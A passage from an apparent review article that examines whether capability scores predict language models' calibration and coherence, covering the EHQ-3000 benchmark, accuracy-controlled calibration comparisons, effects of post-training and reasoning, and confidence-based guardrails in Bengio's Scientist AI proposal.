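The published spread between situations makes it possible to estimate the typical distance from 100 instead, by adding the square of the average to the square of the spread and taking the root. (An appendix describes the spread as variation between runs, but its size matches the published confidence intervals only if it is variation between situations.)

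| Developer | Smaller model → larger model | Average excess over 100 | Typical distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | +6.1 → -5.1 | 13.2 → 8.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini → GPT-5.4 | +13.1 → +10.0 | 15.8 → 12.2 |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3 → Gemini Pro 3.1 | +5.1 → +4.2 | 8.8 → 9.1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Small → Mistral Large | +9.6 → +12.2 | 15.2 → 16.2 |

The larger model was clearly more coherent than the smaller one at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not at Google or Mistral. The Claude tiers are in the expected order on this measure, with Sonnet's typical distance of 10.3 falling between Haiku's and Opus's. On Potash's much harder test, which used later Claude models, Haiku 5.5 was three times as incoherent as Opus 5.5. Within one family, whether a larger model is more coherent depends on the rule and on how the evaluator adds up the violations.

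Differences between developers were at least as large as those between tiers. Gemini Flash 3, the smaller Google model, came closer to 100 than GPT-5.4, the larger OpenAI model. The Claude models also differ in generation as well as tier, because Haiku 4.5 is an earlier release than the two 4.6 models.

### Four upgrades on EHQ-3000

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) introduces EHQ-3000, a benchmark for comparing model generations on 3,000 questions that models usually can't or shouldn't answer. A quarter of the questions concern invented people, places and works, and another quarter concern events after the models' training data ends. The rest either ask for obscure but true facts or supply a document with the answer blacked out and ask for the missing value.

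Fourteen models answered every question without search or extended reasoning. A program sorted the replies into four types: abstentions, hedged answers, unqualified correct answers and unqualified wrong answers. Each model also gave its confidence from 0 to 100 in a separate turn. The Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) combines three scores, each running from 0 to 1:

$$\text{EHQ}=0.30\,R+0.45\,A+0.25\,K$$

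Restraint, $R$, is the share of replies that abstain or hedge. Avoidance, $A$, is one minus the share of unqualified wrong answers. Calibration, $K$, is one minus the ECE, computed only on unqualified answers. $A$ exceeds $R$ by the share of unqualified correct answers, which is small on questions this hard, and $A$ and $R$ correlated at 0.99 across models. Three quarters of the quotient therefore mostly rewards a model for not answering.

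Şenol and colleagues planned to compare eight older models with their successors, but technical problems left four pairs.

| Older model → newer model | Restraint | Avoidance | Calibration | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5.4-mini | 0.275 → 0.280 | 0.347 → 0.369 | 0.304 → 0.631 | 0.315 → 0.408 |
| Llama 3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | 0.365 → 0.425 | 0.441 → 0.511 | 0.537 → 0.606 | 0.442 → 0.509 |
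| Claude 3 Haiku → Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.859 → 0.861 | 0.888 → 0.889 | 0.484 → 0.583 | 0.778 → 0.804 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet → Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.822 → 0.737 | 0.874 → 0.840 | 0.600 → 0.857 | 0.790 → 0.813 |

All four newer models scored higher than the older ones, by 0.052 on average, but four pairs are too few to establish a general trend. If upgrades made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to go up or down, and all four would move in the same direction with probability 2/16. The smallest possible two-sided $p$-value is therefore 0.125. Six pairs that all improved would give 0.03.

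Calibration improved in all four pairs and accounts for about 90% of the average gain in the total, though it has only a quarter of the weight. Restraint hardly changed for GPT's mini models or Claude's Haiku models, rose for Llama, and fell for Claude's Sonnet models, so newer models did not generally decline to answer more often.

The GPT pair is unusually good evidence that calibration can improve because confidence falls. In the comparisons on Humanity's Last Exam, rising accuracy could explain most of the fall in calibration error, but in this pair accuracy barely changed. About 10% of GPT-4o mini's unqualified answers were right, compared with 12% of GPT-5.4-mini's, while ECE fell from 0.70 to 0.37. These figures imply that average confidence in those answers was between about 60% and 80% for GPT-4o mini and at most 49% for GPT-5.4-mini. The newer model answered almost as many impossible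 questions but sounded much less sure of its answers. It was still badly overconfident, and the figures don't show whether it was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

The gain for Claude's Sonnet models is less secure. Each model's calibration score depends on which questions it answered, and any unqualified answer to a question about an invented entity or a blacked-out value is wrong. When Şenol and colleagues gave the four kinds of question equal weight, Claude 5 Sonnet fell from first place to fourth. No score changed by more than 0.060, and other developers' models were much further behind, so the three models above it must have been the other Claude models, including its predecessor. One of the four upgrades therefore became a decline. Equal weighting has its own problem, since some models gave very few answers in some categories, but a gain of 0.023 that becomes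 a loss under another reasonable weighting is weak evidence of progress.

The questions about recent events could also favour or disadvantage newer models. All the events happened after every model's training data ended, but the gap is longer for older models. How well a model recognises that it lacks information about an event may depend on the length of this gap, and the study can't separate this from the effect of the upgrade.

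### The gap between developers

The four Claude models took the top four places. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, scored 0.778, while DeepSeek V4, the best model from any other developer, scored 0.589. The gap of 0.19 is more than three times the average gain from an upgrade and twice the largest gain. GPT-5.4-mini, two years newer than Claude 3 Haiku, ranked twelfth of 14. On this benchmark, a model's developer was a better predictor of its score than whether it was the older or newer model in its pair.

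The program that sorted the replies caused part of the gap. Two people independently classified 560 replies without knowing which model wrote them, and they agreed closely with each other. The program's labels matched the final human labels much less closely, especially for hedged answers, many of which it classified as unqualified. It understated restraint by 0.139 on average, and by 0.116 less for Claude than for other models ($p=0.021$).

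That bias is too small to explain the whole gap. If it affected restraint and avoidance equally, it would add about 0.09 to Claude's quotient relative to the others, less than half of the 0.19 gap. The four Claude models also stayed in the top four places when Şenol and colleagues recomputed the scores from the human labels, but those labels cover only 40 replies per model. The gains of 0.026 and 0.023 for the two Claude upgrades are also much smaller than the errors the program is known to make.

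A model can also score high by declining questions in general. A model that refused every question would have perfect restraint and avoidance, though its calibration, and so its quotient, would be undefined. On the blacked-out documents, the models declined to answer 96.6% of questions when the value was missing and answered 99.2% correctly when the researchers put it back, which is good evidence against blanket refusal. The researchers ran no such check for invented entities, recent events or obscure facts, the categories that gave Claude its lead. Claude models may be better at distinguishing questions they can answer from those they can't, or they may decline more questions of that kind, including ones they could answer.

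### A capability test that everyone passed

Şenol and colleagues used the same restored documents to test capability and planned to compare the results with EHQ. Each model answered 259 questions whose answers were in the text. Together the models scored 99.2%, and each made between zero and five errors. If all the models had the same ability, each would make about two errors on average, and chance alone would easily produce that range.

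A correlation with EHQ would therefore have compared honesty with chance differences in test scores, and the researchers were right not to report one. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude 3 Haiku both made no errors on the test, but their EHQs were 0.41 and 0.78. This rules out the idea that models with low EHQs can't find a fact in a short document. It can't show whether models that score higher on a capability index are more honest about what they don't know.

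Published benchmark scores would have separated the models, but they often come from runs with extended reasoning or software tools, which EHQ-3000 didn't allow. A proper test would run the same models on a hard capability benchmark under the same settings, with enough models from each developer to compare them within families.

### Size and family in one regression

With more models, researchers can estimate the effects of size and family together. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, most with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On eight multiple-choice tasks, they compared each model's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the probability it assigned to the option it chose.

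A model's stated confidence can rise and fall with the probability it assigns to its answers without equaling that probability. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to its answers on three questions and states confidences of 8, 9 and 10 out of 10. The correlation is perfect, but each stated confidence is 0.3 higher than the probability on a 0-to-1 scale. Neither the correlation nor the difference measures calibration, because neither takes into account whether the answers are correct.

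The regression had 363 rows, each for one combination of model, task and prompt, and 28 predictors, including size, family, version and task. With the other predictors held constant, an extra ten billion parameters was associated with a correlation 0.11 higher ($p=0.001$), which is a lot given that the average correlation was only 0.135. Larger models thus ranked their answers more in line with their internal probabilities. Qwen models had a correlation 0.12 higher than Llama models of the same size ($p=0.036$). Neither size nor family had a detectable effect on the distance between the stated numbers and the internal probabilities.

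The small $p$-values deserve some scepticism because the 363 rows come from only 30 models, and rows from the same model aren't independent. The regression also holds constant the average and spread of the stated confidences. If larger models agree better partly because they use more of the scale, this adjustment removes that part of the effect. The regression also gives a single estimate of the effect of size for base and post-trained models together, although the correlation tended to rise with size in base models and stayed level or fell in post-trained ones.

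Zhang and colleagues also compared successive versions within each family. An asterisk in the table marks a change significant at the 5% level.

| Version change | Correlation of stated confidence with internal probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | 0.057 → 0.126* | 0.197 → 0.234 |
| Mistral 0.1 → Mistral 0.2 | 0.125 → 0.116 | 0.258 → 0.204* |
| Mistral 0.2 → Mistral 0.3 | 0.114 → 0.129 | 0.204 → 0.209 |
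| Qwen 2.5 → Qwen 3 | 0.340 → 0.218* | 0.144 → 0.151 |

Only one of the four updates lowered calibration error, and none significantly improved both measures. The average ECE was 0.261 for Llama and 0.186 for Qwen, a larger difference than any single update made. The models are small and predate the leading releases of 2026, so these results don't contradict the calibration gains on EHQ-3000, but they show that a newer version can leave calibration unchanged.

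Qwen 3's correlation is lower, plausibly because its stated confidence varied less across the scale. Among base models with 14 billion parameters, the standard deviation of stated confidence fell from 1.23 points in Qwen 2.5 to 0.71 in Qwen 3. When stated confidence varies less, it can carry less information about the internal probabilities.

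## Experiments that vary size, training or reasoning separately

Even models from the same family usually differ in several ways that could affect calibration, such as network size, training data, post-training and length of reasoning. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one factor while keeping the others fixed, or by comparing models at equal accuracy.

### Size within one series

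Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model was pretrained with the same method on 850 billion tokens, so the models differed almost only in size. The researchers used multiple-choice questions and measured calibration from the probability that a model assigned to each option's letter. In almost every case, ECE fell as size increased. But calibration became much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

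Higher accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. If an overconfident model were equally confident on every task, its ECE would be highest where its accuracy was lowest. But Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across tasks.

Larger models were also better at judging their own answers. Answers that a model rated as probably true were more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with size. It grew even though larger models had a harder task, since small models' answers were easier for any model to judge. This is some of the best evidence that self-knowledge improves with size, but it comes from pretrained models that saw worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, their ratings were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%.

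More recent studies of small open-weight models give weaker evidence that size helps. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), ECE fell with size in every family, but the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. Calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a nearly constant confidence. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with size across five model configurations, while the models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence hardly changed. Five configurations are too few to rule out a modest effect, but they show no sign of the improvement Kadavath and colleagues saw.

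### Three ways to equalise accuracy

In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang and colleagues propose a method for comparing models at equal accuracy, called ACE (Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation). It compares two models in three ways:

- **Instance-aligned** comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The two models then have the same accuracy on the same questions.
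- **Distribution-aligned** comparison keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other model's.
- **Candidate-aligned** comparison puts both models' answers into one pool, and each model gives its confidence in every answer in the pool.

For distribution alignment, suppose model A has accuracy $a_A$ and model B has a lower accuracy $a_B$. Each of A's answers receives the weight

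$$w=\begin{cases}a_B/a_A&\text{if the answer is correct}\\(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)&\text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If A is right 80% of the time and B 50%, each of A's correct answers counts as 0.625 of an answer and each wrong one as 2.5. If both models always give a confidence of 0.9, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.40 before reweighting and both 0.40 after it. This removes A's advantage, which came only from its higher accuracy.

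Yang and colleagues applied ACE to eight pairs of open-weight configurations on five question sets. They measured confidence as a stated number, as the probability of "true" and as agreement among ten samples. Three pairs consisted of a smaller and a larger model. Each of the other five used a single model with extended reasoning on and off, or with high and low reasoning effort.

The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, in percentage points, on 1,500 questions from TriviaQA. Each arrow runs from the smaller model to the larger one, or from less reasoning to more.

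| Comparison | Accuracy (%) | Unadjusted ECE | Distribution-aligned | Instance-aligned | Candidate-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B → 72B | 41.4 → 71.7 | 32.8 → 20.6 | 32.8 → 40.0 | 27.0 → 27.6 | 28.4 → 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | 59.9 → 79.1 | 29.9 → 18.9 | 29.9 → 29.5 | 18.3 → 18.3 | 23.6 → 18.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off → on | 45.3 → 60.3 | 45.2 → 33.8 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 40.3 → 32.5 |
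| Qwen3 32B, thinking off → on | 54.1 → 64.5 | 25.1 → 28.9 | 25.1 → 37.7 | 21.7 → 31.7 | 27.7 → 26.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low → high effort | 52.0 → 60.3 | 22.2 → 25.0 | 22.2 → 31.1 | 19.1 → 27.0 | 22.3 → 25.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low → high effort | 74.9 → 78.8 | 10.8 → 11.8 | 10.8 → 17.0 | 8.6 → 11.4 | 11.0 → 11.4 |

### What happens to the advantage of larger models

The larger Llama model's 11-point advantage almost disappears under both distribution and instance alignment, as it would if higher accuracy fully explained it. For Qwen2.5, distribution alignment reverses the ranking because the larger model made fewer mistakes but was more confident in them. The published Brier scores imply that the 72B model's average squared confidence on its wrong answers was about 0.64, while the 7B model's was at most 0.53. On the questions where both models were right or both were wrong, however, their ECEs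 were almost equal.

The larger models keep their advantage under candidate alignment. Both models in a pair rate the same answers, so they would have the same ECE if they gave every answer the same fixed confidence. The larger model's advantage must therefore come from how it assigns confidence. Size seems to help a model judge a given set of answers more than it helps the model doubt its own answers. This pattern did not hold on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, where the larger Llama model had lower ECE under all three kinds of alignment.

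Distribution alignment can penalise a strong model for confidence that its accuracy justified. Suppose a strong model gives 0.9 to every answer and is right 90% of the time, while a weak one gives 0.55 and is right 50% of the time. The strong model is perfectly calibrated, and the weak one has an ECE of 0.05. Reweighting the strong model to 50% accuracy leaves its confidence at 0.9, so its ECE becomes 0.40 and the ranking reverses. Such a reversal doesn't show that the weaker model is better calibrated. Yang and colleagues recommend distribution alignment as the default measure, but they advise using it together with instance alignment because reversals that appear under both are more convincing.

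In 86 of the 120 combinations of model pair, question set and confidence method (72%), at least one of the three kinds of alignment reversed the original ECE ranking. But if each aligned ranking were an independent coin toss, at least one would contradict the original 87.5% of the time. A stricter count includes only cases where the 95% intervals for the original and aligned differences lie on opposite sides of zero. By that standard, 31 of the 120 ECE rankings and 45 of the Brier rankings reversed, which is still enough to make an unadjusted comparison unreliable when accuracy differs.

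Some of the published figures are inconsistent. GPT-OSS 20B and 120B have the same aligned scores in the size comparison as in the comparisons of reasoning effort, although aligned scores should depend on which two models are being compared. The GPT-OSS size comparison therefore doesn't appear to hold accuracy equal, so the table above omits it. Distribution alignment should also leave the less accurate model's score unchanged. It does on TriviaQA, but on other question sets that model's score sometimes changes.

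A test with partial credit gave the same result as the main Qwen2.5 comparison. Yang and colleagues asked the models what share of test cases they expected a program to pass on each of 500 programming problems. Before alignment, the 72B model's ECE was 8.0 points lower than the 7B model's. It was 8.5 points higher than the 7B model's after distribution alignment and 5.9 points higher after instance alignment.

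### Turning reasoning on and off

Comparing thinking modes is a cleaner experiment than comparing sizes because the weights stay the same. On TriviaQA, more reasoning raised accuracy in all four models in the table but also raised unadjusted ECE in three of them. In those three, stated confidence most likely rose more than accuracy.

On GPQA Diamond, unadjusted scores give the opposite impression. More reasoning raised the accuracy of the same four models by 16 to 18 points and lowered the ECE of their stated confidence in every case. Under both distribution and instance alignment, however, all four had higher ECE with more reasoning. Some of the differences were only about one point, too small to rely on with 198 questions. Even so, the results undermine the earlier conclusion that thinking modes make models better judges of their own answers, at least when measured by stated confidence.

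Extended reasoning can improve calibration when confidence is measured by agreement between samples. On TriviaQA, distribution-aligned ECE for this measure fell from 11.9 to 4.7 points when Qwen3 8B used extended reasoning, and from 13.3 to 9.0 when GPT-OSS 20B used high effort. It also fell for Qwen3 32B but barely changed for GPT-OSS 120B. Extended reasoning may therefore make agreement between a model's answers a better guide to whether they are correct, while making its stated confidence less trustworthy. But under candidate alignment, this measure was better calibrated with less reasoning for all four models, so the conclusion depends on how the researchers equalise accuracy.

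There is little evidence that reasoning generally improves consistency. *VAL-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models express consistent beliefs, found a meaningful gain only for Qwen3's thinking models. In Potash's coherence test, longer reasoning was not associated with smaller contradictions either.

### Before and after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues had already found in 2022 that versions of their models post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) were badly miscalibrated. The researchers largely fixed this by raising each option's probability to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ of 2.5, and rescaling the results to sum to one. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.98 to 0.83. The adjustment doesn't change the order of the options, so the RLHF models still had useful information about which answers were likely to be right, but their probabilities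 were too extreme.

The same temperature worked on three sets of questions, but a single temperature may not work on every set. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* gives 0.97 as the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is another early source for the finding that RLHF harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites it alongside Kadavath and colleagues, and explains why calibration might survive some kinds of training but not others. The study measures semantic calibration, which concerns an answer's meaning rather than its exact words. The researchers asked each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and compared the largest group's share with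 how often its answer was right.

Nakkiran and colleagues build on the argument by Błasiok and colleagues that training on log loss should remove miscalibration that is easy to fix. But to fix it for whole answers, the model needs some internal estimate, before it writes the first word, of how its answers will be distributed. This leads to the prediction that calibration may fail when training stops using log loss, or when the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't yet written.

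The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, obscure facts and two levels of mathematics. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, and their accuracy did not correlate with their calibration error. These results match the theory's predictions and limit the finding from Kadavath and colleagues to the multiple-choice format. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

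Nakkiran and colleagues isolated the effect of the training objective by comparing a pretrained Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to two post-trained versions of it. One version received only supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers and the same log loss as pretraining. The other also received direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two models were better calibrated. This suggests that the change of objective causes the miscalibration, rather than instruction training as such, but the comparison covers only one series of small models.

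The study tests reasoning by changing the prompt, not by comparing separate reasoning models. When the prompt asked for step-by-step work on mathematics problems, even the pretrained models became underconfident and therefore poorly calibrated. On the easier problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 samples was much lower than its accuracy. Extended reasoning can therefore make a model underconfident by this measure even if the model overstates its confidence in words.

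To test the proposed mechanism, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 models to predict the model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The add-ons predicted poorly for all the step-by-step prompts and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. These were also the settings with high calibration error.

Higher accuracy can't easily explain the harm post-training does to calibration. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, the difference in accuracy between pretrained and post-trained versions shrank or reversed as the models got larger, but the difference in calibration remained. Worked examples in the prompt made the pretrained models much better calibrated but had little effect on the post-trained ones.

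Post-training doesn't harm calibration on every task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found no general loss of calibration from instruction tuning across 41 models. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.173 before post-training to 0.066 after it. That comparison used 500 examples from one dataset, in which the model has to identify what a user wants. Post-training may also have made the models more accurate on such requests, which would lower ECE by itself.

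### Training a model to be calibrated

If post-training can damage calibration, other training might improve it. Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict, from the question alone, how likely they were to answer correctly. For each TriviaQA question, they generated 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The trained 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions, with a discrimination of 0.864 (chance is 0.5).

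The ability carried over only partly to new tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, discrimination fell to 0.606 and the Brier score was 0.431, worse than always answering 0.5. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training raised discrimination on LAMBADA to 0.853 and lowered the Brier score to 0.108. On school-level mathematics, which was never part of the training, the wider training raised discrimination from 0.624 to 0.752 but turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Discrimination generally carried over to new tasks better in larger models, so size may make calibration training more effective even where it doesn't produce calibration by itself.

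*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" differently, to mean that a model's outputs follow a requested distribution. If a user repeatedly asks for a random number from 1 to 10, for example, each number should appear about a tenth of the time. A model could do this perfectly even if its confidence in its factual answers had no relation to whether they were correct.

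Researchers trained 12 models from four families, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to answer requests for one random number from a stated distribution. One method trains the model on numbers drawn from that distribution, and the other trains it to match the correct probability of each possible next token. For example, if the valid outputs are 10, 12 and 25, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is one token, the first digit should be 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6.

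Training used 24 kinds of distribution, and the test included 12 others. Error was measured as the average distance the generated numbers would have to move to match the requested distribution. Both methods reduced this distance by a median factor of two to four. The effect extended to ordinary language, where the trained models spread their probability over 10 to 100 times as many possible first tokens when asked for a random city or animal. When the models wrote multiple-choice questions, the position of the correct option became more balanced, but only partly.

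General ability sometimes fell, especially in arithmetic, and the size of the drop varied between models. The experiment shows that training that takes fairly little compute can change how a model distributes probability, but it doesn't test whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Reinforcement learning could reward that match directly. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and loses the squared difference between its stated confidence $s$ and the outcome. If its chance of being right is $p$, its expected reward is

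$$p-\big[p(1-s)^2+(1-p)s^2\big]$$

The expected reward is highest at $s=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model would therefore get a higher reward by stating its true chance of success, and also by becoming more accurate. Rewarding only correct answers provides no incentive to state that chance truthfully.

### Differences between subjects

Pretraining data and subject matter can also affect the relation between confidence and accuracy. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pretrained small models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then applied supervised fine-tuning to each. They tested the models on 20 benchmarks and measured how closely average confidence followed accuracy from one benchmark to another. The link was strong for science questions but weak for common sense and for tests of word and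 sentence meaning, where it remained weak after fine-tuning.

A strong link of this kind doesn't show that a model is calibrated, since its confidence could still be too high on every benchmark. Each subject had only four to seven benchmarks, so the differences between subjects are uncertain.

For each benchmark, Fan and colleagues also compared the nine mixtures before and after fine-tuning. The mixtures' accuracy before fine-tuning correlated more strongly with their accuracy afterwards at 1 billion parameters than at 240 million (average correlations of 0.59 and 0.49). For confidence, the average correlation was weaker at the larger size (0.41, compared with 0.66 at the smaller). Fine-tuning therefore seems to change the mixtures' relative confidence more in the larger models, even though it preserves more of the differences in accuracy. The larger models also had more than four times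 as much pretraining text, so these results may not be due to size alone.

### Which factors the experiments isolate

The thinking-mode comparisons isolate reasoning best, but they cover only open-weight Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models. The cleanest series on size is still the one from 2022, and the best test of a single post-training step uses one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Fewer studies vary two factors together, as the Llama 3.1 forecasting experiment did with size and post-training. That design matters because post-training may affect small and large models differently. Outside researchers generally can't get the pretrained versions they would need to repeat it on the leading closed models of 2026.

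## Whether a capability index can stand in for a safety measurement

Most people who buy, deploy or regulate a model will never run controlled experiments on it, but they can look up its score on a capability index. They can take a high score as a reason to examine the model more closely, since a more capable model can do more harm, or as evidence that the model is reliable and needs less supervision. The findings on calibration and coherence matter mainly for the second use.

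### An index as a trigger for scrutiny

A capability index can be used to trigger safety testing as long as higher scores go with greater potential for harm. This held in the sample that Ren and colleagues studied, where more capable models also knew more about weapons. Missing a dangerous model is worse than testing a harmless one unnecessarily. An index combines results from many fields, so it could miss a model with unusual skill at hacking but only a moderate overall score.

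Developers can set thresholds for particular capabilities instead of relying on a general index. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions in response. An index can help developers decide which models to test first for such capabilities, but it can't replace the tests.

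An operator who treats a high capability score as evidence of reliability may remove a human check, and then nobody catches the errors that the score didn't predict.

### Safeguards that depend on a model's confidence

Suppose an operator releases a model's answers only when its confidence is above 95% and has it abstain otherwise. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 fall below the threshold and are perfectly calibrated. The other 100 have a confidence of 99%, but only 75 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is only $0.1\times(0.99-0.75)=0.024$, yet a quarter of the released answers are wrong. Abstention needs accurate confidence near the threshold, which a low average error doesn't guarantee.

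Sending doubtful answers to a person depends more on discrimination than on calibration. If a reviewer has time to check one answer in ten, the errors need to be concentrated in the least confident tenth. It hardly matters whether the model assigns those answers a 60% or 90% probability of being correct.

Contradictions among a model's answers can also be a warning sign of error, but more coherent models produce fewer of them. In Potash's test, the gap between a model's direct answer and the value implied by its other answers exceeded 0.5 log-odds in 32 of 130 comparisons for Claude Haiku 5.5, but in only 2 for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers still differed from the truth by 0.34 log-odds on average, or about 8 percentage points for probabilities near 50%, and nearly all of that error occurred without a large contradiction.

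Coherence matters most directly for systems that combine many of a model's probabilities, because if those probabilities are incoherent, the result can depend on how the system breaks a question into parts.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025, is the clearest example. It is a design for a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements in detail.

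The first step is to prepare the data so that most text enters the training set as a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date. The claim itself becomes a separate statement whose truth the predictor has to estimate. The predictor can then learn that a flat-earth society published a claim about gravity without treating the claim as fact.

The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given the starting assumptions and all the data. The training objective is zero only if the predictor matches this posterior on every question. Since the posterior follows the rules of probability, a predictor that gives inconsistent probabilities can't have matched it.

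The finished system could answer a question $y$ in context $x$ directly. It could also use a second component, the Explainer, to propose possible explanations $z$, and average over them:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx\sum_z Q(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

The predictor $Q$ supplies every probability in the sum. Bengio and colleagues expect its direct answers to be fast but potentially incoherent, which is partly why they introduce the averaging. If training succeeded completely, direct answers and averaging would give the same result.

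The system's main safeguard could fail if a direct estimate of the chance of harm disagrees with the estimate from averaging over explanations. This safeguard is a guardrail that estimates how much releasing an answer or allowing an action would raise the log-odds of a specified harm compared with abstaining. It withholds the output if the increase exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the chance of harm is 1% if the system abstains. A direct estimate of 2% for acting raises the log-odds by 0.70, so the guardrail allows the action. If averaging over explanations gives 4%, the increase is 1.42 and the guardrail blocks the same action.

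Bengio and colleagues also define a stricter standard than average calibration, which they call epistemic caution. At a tolerance of 0.1, a predictor fails on a question if it assigns a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, assuming the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions users ask.

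Another consistency condition is that a prediction should still be correct after people react to it. Suppose announcing a probability $q$ of a shortage leads people to hoard, so that the true probability becomes $0.2+0.5q$. Announcing 0.2 would raise the probability to 0.3, making the prediction wrong. Only 0.4 would be correct once announced, because $0.2+0.5(0.4)=0.4$.

The safety argument concerns harms that would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that

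$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, before training favours any of them. $C$ is the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that $R$ is tiny because few predictors would make the right combination of errors by accident. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Consistency also helps, because a false explanation that doesn't support its conclusion produces conflicting probabilities, which the objective penalises.

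The bound is only as strong as the case that both numbers are small, and that case rests on argument rather than measurements of a working system. The bound also leaves out honest mistakes, since a perfectly coherent predictor can still underestimate a danger if the data are too thin or its starting assumptions are wrong.

Current assistants haven't had this training, and Potash's results show what could go wrong if someone used them in place of a model that has. The contradictions that persisted across wordings varied from item to item, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove them. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers tended to be lower than the values implied by its other answers, and Haiku's tended to be higher. If Gemini's tendency extended to questions about harm, a guardrail that relied on its direct answers would understate risk.

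A guardrail must also predict what an action would cause, which can differ from what usually accompanies that action. In one of Potash's items, most slowly charged batteries came from a production line whose batteries coped better with slow charging. Of the slowly charged batteries, 67% kept most of their capacity, but only 60.5% would if every battery were charged slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67% when asked about charging a random battery slowly, although its answers to the component questions implied 60.5%. Five of the seven models had practically no contradictions on the causal items, and the other two each made one error like DeepSeek's.

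When a system has been trained for consistency, evaluators need to know whether the training worked. A high score on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks would provide little evidence about that.

### The test a proxy must pass

A safety proxy should predict the safety property among the models a user would choose between, including successive releases and tiers within one family. It should also leave little variation unexplained. A rank correlation of $\rho$ accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the variation in ranks. Among the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, preference cycles on questions tended to be rarer in more capable models. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.65, which accounts for about 42% of the variation. Without the models that strongly favoured one position, the magnitude was 0.43, which accounts for about 18%.

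A correlation of 0.65 reduces the typical error in guessing a model's rank by only 24%, since $\sqrt{1-0.65^2}$ is about 0.76. A correlation of 0.43 reduces it by 10%.

The choice becomes harder among leading models, because their scores are close together. If the relation between score and property stays the same but the standard deviation of scores shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its original size, the correlation becomes

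$$r_{\text{narrow}}=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

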